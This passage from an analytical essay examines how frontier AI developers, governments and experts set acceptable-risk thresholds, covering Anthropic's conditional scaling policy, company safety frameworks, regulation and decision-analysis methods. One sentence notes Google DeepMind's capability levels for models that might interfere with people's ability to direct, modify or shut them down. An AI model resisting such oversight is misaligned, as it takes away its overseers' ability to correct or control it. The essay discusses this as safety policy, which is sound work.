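| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
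| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has therefore made its risk ceiling depend on a gap floor. It promises to delay a dangerous model when it has a significant lead, but does not say how many months or index points count as significant. The policy contains no promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, the situation that worries people most.

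Anthropic did add some procedural checks. If industry-wide risk is high and the company justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must explain how it compares with competitors, what benefits its work brings and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the company's risk report. These checks make the reasoning easier to examine, but do not limit how much risk the company may accept.

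In April, Anthropic added a line to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* saying it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which softens the policy slightly. The line appears in version 3.4, dated 8 July. The company's list of changes describes the April revisions as mostly clarifications.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that the world's risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful company can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement:

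- **Unclear thresholds.** The company often could not tell whether a model had passed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial did not settle how dangerous they were.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped.
- **Safeguards it could not provide alone.** It cites a RAND report that considers the highest level of protection against theft by states "currently not possible".

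Only some of this supports a policy that depends on competitors. A company that can't tell whether it has passed a threshold might need a better test or a wider safety margin, whatever its competitors are doing. The fact that some safeguards are impossible is a stronger reason, because under the old policy Anthropic might have had to stop indefinitely while others continued, but the old promise appeared to mean that it would. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and argued that the company could have stated the condition from the beginning.

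In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, fear that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not have kept.

Anthropic has since slowed down without a rule that clearly required it. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues. *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* (Tahiti Infos) reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve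 safety* (CNN, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

The delay is some evidence that a company with a conditional policy can show restraint. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if a pause threatened its position, since six weeks is short compared with most estimates of the US lead over China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the delay, rejects a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That is also a gap floor, which limits how long any pause could last.

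### Does announcing a floor help?

The answer depends on whether the firm promises to pace unconditionally or only if its rival does too. In the invented example with a 3 per cent hazard, suppose a firm announces that it will pace no matter what. Its rival can then earn 12.5 by pacing or 16.7 by racing, so it races. If the firm instead announces that it will pace only as long as its rival does, and can see immediately when the rival speeds up, the rival still earns 12.5 by pacing but only 11.1 by racing, so it paces. A conditional promise can sustain pacing at any hazard from 2 per cent upwards, whereas the rival gains by racing against an unconditional promise whenever the hazard is below 5 per cent.

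This supports Anthropic's decision to make its policy conditional, but less strongly than it might seem. The firms in the example are already pacing, and each has to keep pacing to avoid a race. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors' safety begins only when there is strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models has contained the risk. If three developers each promised to become safe once the other two had done so, none would ever have to start. Even if two were ready to act, neither would have to as long as the third was careless.

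Amodei believes that companies can set an example without waiting for each other. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Anthropic also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and a company gives up much less by adopting a framework than by stopping a training run. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this approach works best if Anthropic stays near the front, which encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices.

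A country that announces a gap floor has a reason to exaggerate. If it admits that it could tolerate a six-month lag, its rival may try to build a lead that large. The countries in the earlier example could tolerate lags of 3 and 6 months, but if each publicly demanded a one-month lead, no gap would appear acceptable to both. Statements that every month counts are therefore poor evidence of what a government would accept. They can still do harm if the rival believes them and concludes that racing is its only option.

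Any of these promises is worth more if rivals can check it. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's leaders argued in an essay published the same day as Amodei's that, without shared standards, a laboratory that slows down on its own cannot know whether others are doing the same. They proposed agreed limits on capability but did not say who would verify them or what would happen to a company that broke them. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could confirm to other American companies that Anthropic's training delay is real, but a Chinese developer would have to decide whether to trust them.

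## Who sets the floors now, and who has a claim to?

The companies that build frontier AI currently decide how much risk is acceptable. Laws in California and the European Union require them to write down their safety rules but let them set the acceptable level of risk. Twelve companies had published such rules by December 2025, and none had stated the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept.

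### What companies count as severe harm

OpenAI uses two thresholds for harm at once. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people and cost $5 billion would count under the governance framework but not under the *Preparedness Framework*. When it published the governance framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

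A definition of harm determines which events count, and a risk ceiling limits how likely those events may be. Two companies could both count any incident with more than 50 deaths, yet one might accept a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in 10. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It puts no number on those levels, so outsiders can't tell how high a probability of harm it would accept.

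Other large developers differ in what they count and what they promise to do about it. The table shows the policies that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed in 2025.

| Company | What counts as severe harm | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Stop development if a model would uniquely enable such an outcome and safeguards fail |
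| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | It "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risk is "material and unjustifiable" |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", which it does not define | Add safeguards from a list of those it "may include" |

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, which are abilities that, without safeguards, could heighten the risk of severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, quotes the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches that level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines probability with severity, so this wording comes closer to a risk ceiling than a death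 count does. However, it doesn't specify how much additional harm is too much.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The company sets no criteria for accepting this risk because it regards the new levels as exploratory.

### Who decides inside a company

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders make the final decision to approve or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

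OpenAI applied these rules to its Astra model in 2026. Its framework has a "Critical" level for abilities that could open a new route to severe harm. For hacking, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development at that point until it had specified strong enough safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the level and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI therefore wrote the threshold, judged when Astra had crossed it and specified the safeguards that its rules required.

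In August, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* after Astra came close to the Critical level (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Constantin also covered a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

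A rewrite can tighten or loosen a floor. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and in August it published a final framework without the capability thresholds. Anthropic changed its policy more openly in February 2026, when it made its promise to delay dangerous models depend partly on its competitors.

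At many companies, an outsider can't tell who has the final say. SaferAI, which produced the 2025 assessment, found that most frameworks leave it unclear who could veto a decision. At least half the companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

### How well do the frameworks define acceptable risk?

SaferAI's researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked it for consistency.

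Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Meta did best with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Most companies did better at describing unacceptable outcomes in words, for which Meta scored 75 per cent, but no company scored above 10 per cent on probability. They also scored almost nothing for seeking advice from outside experts or the public when choosing a tolerance.

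*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives companies overall scores ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. It calculates that a company could score 54 per cent by copying the best existing practice on every criterion, but only 39 per cent in the part of the assessment that includes risk tolerance. Companies that want to improve their floors therefore have few good examples among their rivals.

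These scores rate the companies' written frameworks rather than their safety. A company may be more careful in private than its framework suggests, or may ignore its own promises. The researchers scored Anthropic on a May 2025 policy that the company has since replaced. SaferAI was not a complete outsider, since it had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the assessment, had led the earlier work that supplied the criteria.

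A company also earns credit in the assessment for stating a tolerance, whatever the tolerance is. One that openly accepted a 10 per cent yearly chance of a million deaths could score very well on that criterion. The researchers acknowledge that they checked whether commitments existed, not whether they were good. Even so, publishing such a reckless tolerance would at least allow people to object to it.

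In 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reached a similar finding from a more pessimistic starting point in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. None of the five frameworks they reviewed, including OpenAI's original 2023 version, stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or included a plan for estimating it. The paper is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series in which authors speak for themselves, not for the institute.

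Their main objection is that a list of known dangers is a poor guide to the total risk. A company works out how a model could cause a disaster and tests for the necessary abilities, but the tests can miss an ability, and the company may not have thought of every danger. In a hypothetical example, the dangers on a company's list add up to a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the company sees a one in 20 chance that it has overlooked a danger carrying a 20 per cent risk. That possibility adds one percentage point, five times as much as everything on the list.

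Collman and colleagues want companies to publish such estimates even when they are guesses. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the limits at which it would stop. They also criticise Anthropic for leaving highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. In their view, this lack of understanding does not justify the omission, though a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would.

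A guessed number can create false confidence, as Ziosi and colleagues warn about risk scores in general. But a company that declines to estimate a model's risk and releases it anyway is still acting as if the risk were small enough. The argument for publishing estimates doesn't depend on the three authors' belief that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster.

OpenAI has since answered part of this criticism. Collman and colleagues complained that companies treat test results as the most a model can do. In its governance framework, OpenAI now treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Neither change shows the public how much risk the company will accept.

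### What governments require

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes text requiring each developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though SaferAI considers it unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise little and to keep their promises vague, so that they are harder to break.

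Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. If a model passed the highest tier, the company would have to add another, but it would choose that tier itself, and the requirement includes no maximum probability of harm. New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

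The White House has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. These measures check a company's conduct but do not set an acceptable level of risk. Nor do the embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pledged to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

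Auditors and evaluators can still influence a floor. If they find a model more dangerous than its developer claimed, the developer might come under pressure to delay its release. When a framework refers only to "acceptable levels", however, an auditor can confirm that the company followed its procedure but cannot judge whether it accepted too much risk.

### Who decides in other dangerous industries

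Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. It finds that government agencies in those four industries commonly define acceptable risk, and companies have to prove that they meet the standard. In AI, companies define the standard themselves, and governments examine models mainly when developers volunteer them. Behrens and Özcan call this an inversion of normal practice.

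In the United States, the nuclear regulator expects operators to show that the chance of core damage at a reactor is below 1 in 10,000 a year. The French limit is ten times stricter. Both countries require operators to hold a licence, apply the same rules to all of them and inspect them regularly.

Agencies that license medicines weigh each drug's benefits against its side effects instead of using a single number, so a risk that is acceptable in a cancer drug may be unacceptable in a cold remedy. But in all four industries, a public body judges the company's case.

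This comparison's evidence on AI ends in October 2024, before California's law and the EU code. Those rules have made company frameworks more visible and in some cases enforceable, but companies still choose the level of risk.

The precedent suggests that governments can legitimately set a floor, but it is weaker evidence that they would choose a good one for AI, because many regulators learned from accidents. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams only in 1978, after several major failures. After a global AI catastrophe, a government might have no chance to apply what it learned.

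### The case for developers

Several groups have a claim to set the floor, and Mengesha observes that none of them has authority over every part of the problem. Developers know the most about their own models and can change a threshold as soon as they learn something new, whereas a number in a law could soon be out of date. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft defending its qualitative thresholds on the grounds that they allow flexibility while people are still learning how to assess the risks.

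Developers also have a lot to lose from a strict floor. Collman and colleagues expect an honest estimate of the total risk to discourage investors and make politicians ask whether the companies should exist. Mengesha adds that vague commitments help companies keep their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Even an honest company would count mainly its own losses, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do.

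The argument from knowledge supports a smaller role for developers than the one they now have. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but that knowledge doesn't qualify the engineer to decide how much danger other people should accept.

### The case for governments, and the problem of borders

Elected governments have authority that companies lack. They already balance public safety against access to new products in other industries, and voters can remove them if they do it badly. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that any move to fully self-improving AI must depend on "informed democratic choices". But under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders still make the final decision about a model.

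The strongest objection is that AI risk extends beyond any one government's authority. Nuclear regulators can tolerate different national limits because most of the harm from a reactor accident falls on the country that approved the reactor, or on its neighbours. A global AI catastrophe would harm everyone. If one country limits its developers to a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and another allows 1 per cent, people in the stricter country face a total risk of about 1.1 per cent, so the limit they voted for barely affects their safety.

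Governments also have a stake in the race. US officials describe AI as a contest the country has to win, and a government that wants the largest possible lead may choose a loose risk ceiling for the same reason a company would. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, has little reason to approve a dangerous reactor just because a rival country might build one first.

Common international rules could reduce both problems. In the post that Business Today describes, OpenAI calls for shared definitions of good evidence and minimum standards for safeguards. Countries would still have to agree on how much risk may remain after companies apply the safeguards. They have never fully agreed on this for nuclear power. Behrens and Özcan note that many international nuclear standards are not binding and leave the exact limits to national authorities.

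### Experts and the public

Independent experts could set a floor without answering to shareholders or voters. Mengesha proposes that a technical panel with rotating members choose the scenarios and audit rules for his registry of crisis plans. This would make it harder for industry or officials to control it. Most of the AI experts in the survey that Raman and colleagues cite wanted third parties to have this role.

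Experts are better placed to estimate the risk than to say how much is tolerable, and they disagree widely even about the estimates. A panel of experts that announced a ceiling of 1 per cent would be making a moral judgement for everyone, and its technical authority might discourage people from questioning that judgement.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to keep the two roles apart. Experts would prepare the safety argument, and the person responsible for the decision would have to show that they understood it by explaining it, making predictions from it, challenging it and stating what they had not understood. Barrett and colleagues worked through two scenarios on paper but have not yet tried the tests on real decision makers.

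The public has a claim to a say because ordinary people would bear most of the risk. There is also a practical reason to involve them, since Mengesha expects costly safety measures to meet resistance unless people see the rules as fair. Elections give voters little say over a particular floor because candidates also differ on many other subjects. A government could instead put the question to a representative group of citizens and give them time and expert help.

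A critic could object to this idea by citing Barrett and colleagues, who hold that nobody can make an adequate decision without sufficient understanding. Many citizens might struggle with very small probabilities, but this requirement could also disqualify a chief executive who approves a release after reading a short summary. The requirement is a reason to inform whoever decides, and does not by itself favour company leaders over citizens.

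### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier AI developer, and their citizens would be harmed by a global catastrophe without having voted for any government that could prevent it. Behrens and Özcan treat cross-border harm as one of the two features that should shape AI risk management. Wider participation is possible, as in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards with 193 member states, most of which do not build airliners.

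Those states have some leverage in aviation because they can refuse to let an unsafe airline land. But banning an AI model doesn't protect a country from a pandemic that someone starts elsewhere with the model's help. International bodies have also found it easier to agree on principles than on limits. UNESCO's 193 members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and Behrens and Özcan describe it as general guidance with no binding rules.

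Giving every country a veto would create another problem, because the strictest country would set the floor for all the others. People in poorer countries would not necessarily choose a strict floor, since in Jones's model people with more to gain from growth accept more risk. The case for including these countries is therefore that their people are exposed to the risk, whatever floor they would prefer. A floor that American or Chinese officials chose for them could be too strict or too loose.

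### Floors that nobody announces

A company can set a floor without stating one. If its safeguards cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 2 per cent to 0.8 per cent and its leaders approve the release, they have accepted a risk of 0.8 per cent, even if nobody calculated it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes the same point about companies that choose safeguards without stating a risk tolerance, and adds that this makes the choice hard for outsiders to examine.

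An analyst can also determine the result by supplying a threshold that the decision maker left out. In the earlier invented comparison of three policies, a minister might ask for the most robust policy with a risk of at most 5 per cent but forget to set a minimum lead for the country. The analyst will recommend joint pacing if they enter zero months as a neutral value, but safer racing if they copy a three-month lead from an older study. Leaving the lead out of the calculation treats any lag as acceptable and again favours joint pacing. The minister may see only the name of the winning policy. Barrett and colleagues would have the decision maker record how the analyst framed the decision and why, which would at least bring the missing number to the minister's attention.

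Deadlines can have the same effect. Behrens and Özcan cite OpenAI's o1 model, on which an outside group did not have enough time to run its tests. Whoever keeps to a release date without the test results has accepted the remaining uncertainty.

When officials cannot agree on a risk ceiling, the outcome depends on whether the developer needs their permission to release a model. Under a law that gives a government 30 days to block a new model, for example, officials might estimate the yearly risk at 0.8 per cent but disagree over whether the ceiling should be 0.5 or 1 per cent. If they were still undecided after 30 days, the company could release the model, as it could have done under the looser ceiling. If the law instead required a licence before release, the same disagreement would keep the model off the market, as the stricter ceiling would have done. Nuclear operators need such a licence,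 so an undecided regulator delays the reactor. Behrens and Özcan found nothing comparable for frontier AI in 2024.

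## What can analysts do when people disagree about the floor?

Officials who disagree about the floor may still want the same policy. An analyst can check by repeating the calculation for each proposed floor and showing all the results, instead of choosing one floor for everyone.

### A map of floors

The earlier invented example scored racing, safer racing and joint pacing in six scenarios. The table below extends it to twelve pairs of floors. Each cell names the policy that meets both floors in the most scenarios, with the number of those scenarios in brackets.

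| Risk ceiling | Lead of at least 0 months | Lead of at least 3 months | Lead of at least 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Joint pacing (2) | Joint pacing (2) | All three tie (1) |
| 2 per cent | Joint pacing (3) | Safer racing and joint pacing tie (2) | Safer racing (2) |
| 5 per cent | Joint pacing (5) | Safer racing (4) | Safer racing (3) |
| 10 per cent | Safer racing and joint pacing tie (5) | Racing and safer racing tie (4) | Racing (4) |

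Joint pacing is the sole best option in four of the twelve combinations, safer racing in three, and racing in one. The other four are ties. Joint pacing and safer racing are each best or tied for best in seven combinations, and racing in three.

Officials can use the map to see which of their disagreements matter. If they all accept parity, those who want a ceiling of 1, 2 or 5 per cent can support joint pacing without agreeing on a figure. With a ceiling of 5 per cent, however, the winning option depends on whether they choose parity or a three-month lead, so that choice is worth debating. The numbers in brackets also matter, because with a 1 per cent ceiling and parity, joint pacing wins but still fails in four of the six scenarios.

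Choosing the policy that wins the most cells would be a mistake. Counting cells treats 1 per cent and 10 per cent as equally reasonable limits on the risk of catastrophe, which is a value judgement. The count also depends on which floors the analyst lists. Adding a row for a 0.5 per cent ceiling would give joint pacing three more outright wins, while adding one for a 15 per cent ceiling would give racing two more.

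The US government has let people test their own floors in planning for the Colorado River, which supplies seven states and Mexico. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes a website, launched in November 2023, where users choose or design a plan for the river's two largest reservoirs and set their own performance requirements. The site then calculates how often the plan meets them. According to the Bureau's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool*, the site covers more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, demand and starting conditions, and keeps the source of every plan anonymous. A negotiator can therefore test a concession without revealing it to the other side. Such privacy would be valuable in an AI race, where governments have reason to hide how large a lag they could tolerate.

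Maps become unwieldy as the number of outcomes grows. Three floors with ten possible values each produce 1,000 combinations. The agency's January 2026 draft plan contains more than 100 analyses covering 17 subjects, from water deliveries to air quality, and specialists helped set the floor for each one in advance.

The draft also states which conditions would make a plan fail. Under one plan, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. The worst ten-year drought on record averaged 11.8 million. People who dispute the odds of a future drought can still compare the 11.9 million threshold with the historical record. The AI race has no comparable record, but an analyst could at least state how fast a rival would have to advance before a pacing policy breached the gap floor.

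### Fuzzy floors

Sometimes people cannot give an exact floor even for themselves. An official may be comfortable with a 1 per cent risk, refuse 3 per cent and feel unsure about anything in between. A fuzzy floor represents this by scoring a result 1 if it is fully acceptable, 0 if it is unacceptable, and between 0 and 1 if it falls in the range where the official is unsure.

In *Possibilistic response surfaces*, Lachaut and Tilmant (2021) tried this on two reservoirs in Quebec that protect the town of Weedon from floods. They compared an approximation of the current operating rule with an alternative that slightly changed how the reservoirs prepare for floods and release water in an emergency. They gave full credit when the river stayed below flood level at least 97 per cent of the time and none when it did so less than 93 per cent of the time, whereas a conventional analysis might set a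 single threshold at 95 per cent.

They simulated 4,008 versions of 30 years of river flow and divided each into five-year periods. From the results, they estimated how likely the reservoirs were to meet each of ten floors within the band, given the yearly volume of water and how unevenly it arrived. They then averaged the ten estimates.

With either kind of floor, the alternative rule did better than the current rule near the climate projections, but it looked less safe with the fuzzy floor. The share of projections in conditions where the alternative had at least a 1 per cent chance of an unacceptable result was zero with the fixed floor and 1.1 per cent on the equivalent fuzzy measure. For the current rule, the share rose from 2.3 to 6.3 per cent. In conditions so severe that neither rule was likely to succeed, the current rule did better throughout with the fixed floor. With the fuzzy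 floor, the alternative did better where the yearly flow was moderate but very uneven.

Partial credit can correct one fault of a pass-or-fail test. In the earlier comparison of policies E and F, E won by 99 passes to 97, although it had an 80 per cent risk in one scenario and F only narrowly missed the ceiling in three. If credit instead falls steadily from 1 at a risk of 1 per cent to 0 at 3 per cent, F wins by about 98 points to 54. But with a narrower band, from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent, E wins again by 99 to 97. In both cases an 80 per cent risk gets zero credit, the same as a risk just above the band.

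Somebody therefore has to choose the width of the band and how quickly credit falls within it. Lachaut and Tilmant chose their band to illustrate the method, and they leave open how best to set one with the people affected. Because they averaged the results for ten floors, their method resembles averaging several cells of a map. If ten officials each held one of those floors, the average would show how satisfied they were as a group, but not whether the same three were left unsatisfied every time.

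### Letting people adjust their floors

An official who has never seen the consequences of a floor may choose one that no policy can meet. In *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization*, Shavazipour and Engberg Sundström (2024) let a forestry expert see the consequences of the requirements and then revise them. The task was to schedule a year's harvest from 250 plots in southern Sweden without knowing exactly how much timber each held. A computer produced 109 plans and tested them in 1,000 scenarios.

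The expert first looked at how widely the results varied, then set the floors. Each month's harvest could differ from demand by at most 20 per cent for spruce and 30 per cent for pine and for deciduous trees. The expert also asked for plans that met these floors in at least 95 per cent of scenarios during the first three months. Only one plan did, and it performed badly later in the year, meeting the floor for deciduous timber in only 29 per cent of scenarios in the sixth month.

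In the second round, the expert accepted 90 per cent for the first three months, which left eleven plans. Minimum scores for the later months reduced these to three. The expert chose the plan that spread the work most evenly, because the other two relied on very few plots in one of the wet autumn months, when bad roads might stop the harvest. The model did not include this risk.

The expert kept the original limits of 20 and 30 per cent and changed only how often a plan had to meet them. That frequency is a second threshold, and people can disagree about it too. One official might insist that a policy keep risk below 2 per cent in 99 per cent of scenarios, while another accepts 80 per cent of scenarios.

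In the AI example, the order in which people relax their floors can decide the outcome. With a ceiling of 1 per cent and a four-month lead, all three policies tie, with one pass each. Safer racing wins if the officials then raise the ceiling to 2 per cent, but joint pacing wins if they reduce the lead to three months instead. Whoever proposes the first concession has a lot of influence, so the analyst should show the effect of relaxing each floor before anyone agrees to relax one.

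### Giving each party its own score

An analyst can score every policy separately against each party's floors instead of looking for a shared floor. Suppose a safety official accepts a 1 per cent risk and parity, while a defence official accepts a 10 per cent risk but wants a four-month lead. The table shows how many of the six scenarios satisfy each official.

| Official | Racing | Safer racing | Joint pacing |
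|---|---|---|---|
| Safety official | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Defence official | 4 | 3 | 1 |

This shows the conflict but doesn't resolve it. Adding the two officials' scores would favour racing, with a total of five against four and three for the other policies, mainly because the defence official's requirements are easier to meet. Adding scores therefore favours whoever has the looser requirements. Choosing the policy with the best score from its less satisfied official would produce a tie, because every policy gets only one pass from that official.

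The Swedish plans show the same choice with real data. The plan the expert picked met the floor for spruce in every scenario in eleven of the twelve months, and in 99.6 per cent of scenarios in the other. It did less well for pine and deciduous timber, particularly in the last three months. One of the rejected plans met the floor for every kind of timber in at least 65 per cent of scenarios in every month. If a different mill bought each kind, the expert's choice would have made the spruce mill's supply more secure at the expense of the other two. That was defensible for a single planner, since spruce made up most of the demand, but the other mills might have preferred the rejected plan.

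Neighbouring water utilities face this problem as separate organisations. Herman, Zeff and colleagues studied robustness trade-offs between the parties to a regional water plan in *Beyond optimality* (2014). Trindade, Reed and colleagues looked for coordinated drought plans for the Research Triangle region of North Carolina in *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi-city robustness conflicts using many-objective optimization* (2017). They list population growth, drought and limited coordination between neighbouring municipalities among the region's deep uncertainties.

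Slides by Reed and Herman describe water utilities that can transfer water to each other and must each decide how high the risk of a shortage has to be before they restrict customers' use. In an invented example, a city with a large reservoir restricts use early, which leaves more water for its neighbour to buy. The neighbour then meets its floor in 80 per cent of scenarios instead of 50, but the first city meets its own in 75 per cent instead of 90, because its customers face restrictions too often. The regional average rises from 70 to 77.5 per cent, yet the first city has a good reason to leave the agreement. A careful AI developer that slows down while its rivals benefit is in a similar position.

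For this reason, a high average is not enough to hold a partnership together. In *Power and Pathways*, Gold, Reed and colleagues study whether cooperation between water utilities is stable, how power is distributed among the partners, and how robust their plans are. Analysts of an AI agreement would need to ask the same questions and compare each party's score under the agreement with what it could achieve alone.

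### Policies acceptable under several value systems

People may disagree about which outcomes count as well as how good they must be. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, tested policies for sustainable development under four value systems. Two counted only income and life expectancy, one in rich countries and the other worldwide. The other two covered the same populations but also gave weight to environmental damage.

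They rejected several candidate policies before finding one that did well under all four systems in a wide range of futures. Under this policy, governments would set ten-year environmental targets and adjust their measures each year to reach them, as long as the cost stayed within limits. A person who cared only about growth and one who cared about nature could both accept it, for different reasons.

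The study measured success by regret rather than against a fixed floor. RAND experts stood in for the people who would have had to agree. Lempert, Popper and Bankes acknowledge their four measures do not represent the values of real people, and they offer the study as a demonstration rather than policy advice.

Its most useful lesson for an AI race is that analysts can design a new policy when people cannot agree on the existing ones. Suppose the country in the invented example paces jointly in the two mildest scenarios and races in the other four. If it can tell early which scenario it is in, and loses nothing by switching, this policy satisfies the safety official in two scenarios and the defence official in three. That matches the safety official's best score and is one below the defence official's best.

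Although the policy otherwise looks like an excellent compromise, it raises the risk of catastrophe in the harshest scenario to 15 per cent, from 9 per cent under joint pacing. The safety official's score doesn't change, because both figures are above the 1 per cent ceiling. A policy can therefore win a cautious party's support by allowing more risk in scenarios where that party's floor was already out of reach.

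A later paper, *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020), addresses disputes in which people disagree about the nature of the problem itself. Lempert and Turner analyse each worldview separately, including its beliefs about how the world works, and then examine how the policy that suits one worldview would perform if another were right. In the first invented comparison of racing and pacing, supporters of racing would not have to give up their own view to see that its score would fall from 100 to 0 if AI systems proved hard to control.

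### Averages, vetoes and bargains

If the parties need a single pair of floors, they have to combine their separate pairs. The next table applies three rules for doing this to the floors of the safety official (1 per cent, parity) and the defence official (10 per cent, four months).

| Rule | Combined floors | Passes for racing, safer racing and joint pacing | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 5.5 per cent, 2 months | 2, 4, 3 | Safer racing |
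| Average, with the ceiling halfway in ratio | 3.2 per cent, 2 months | 2, 2, 3 | Joint pacing |
| Strictest of each | 1 per cent, 4 months | 1, 1, 1 | None |

An ordinary average of the ceilings favours the person who tolerates more risk, because 5.5 is proportionally much closer to 10 than to 1. The second rule treats a move from 1 to 3.2 per cent as equal to a move from 3.2 to 10 per cent, since each roughly triples the risk. Neither scale is neutral, and the choice between them determines the winner here.

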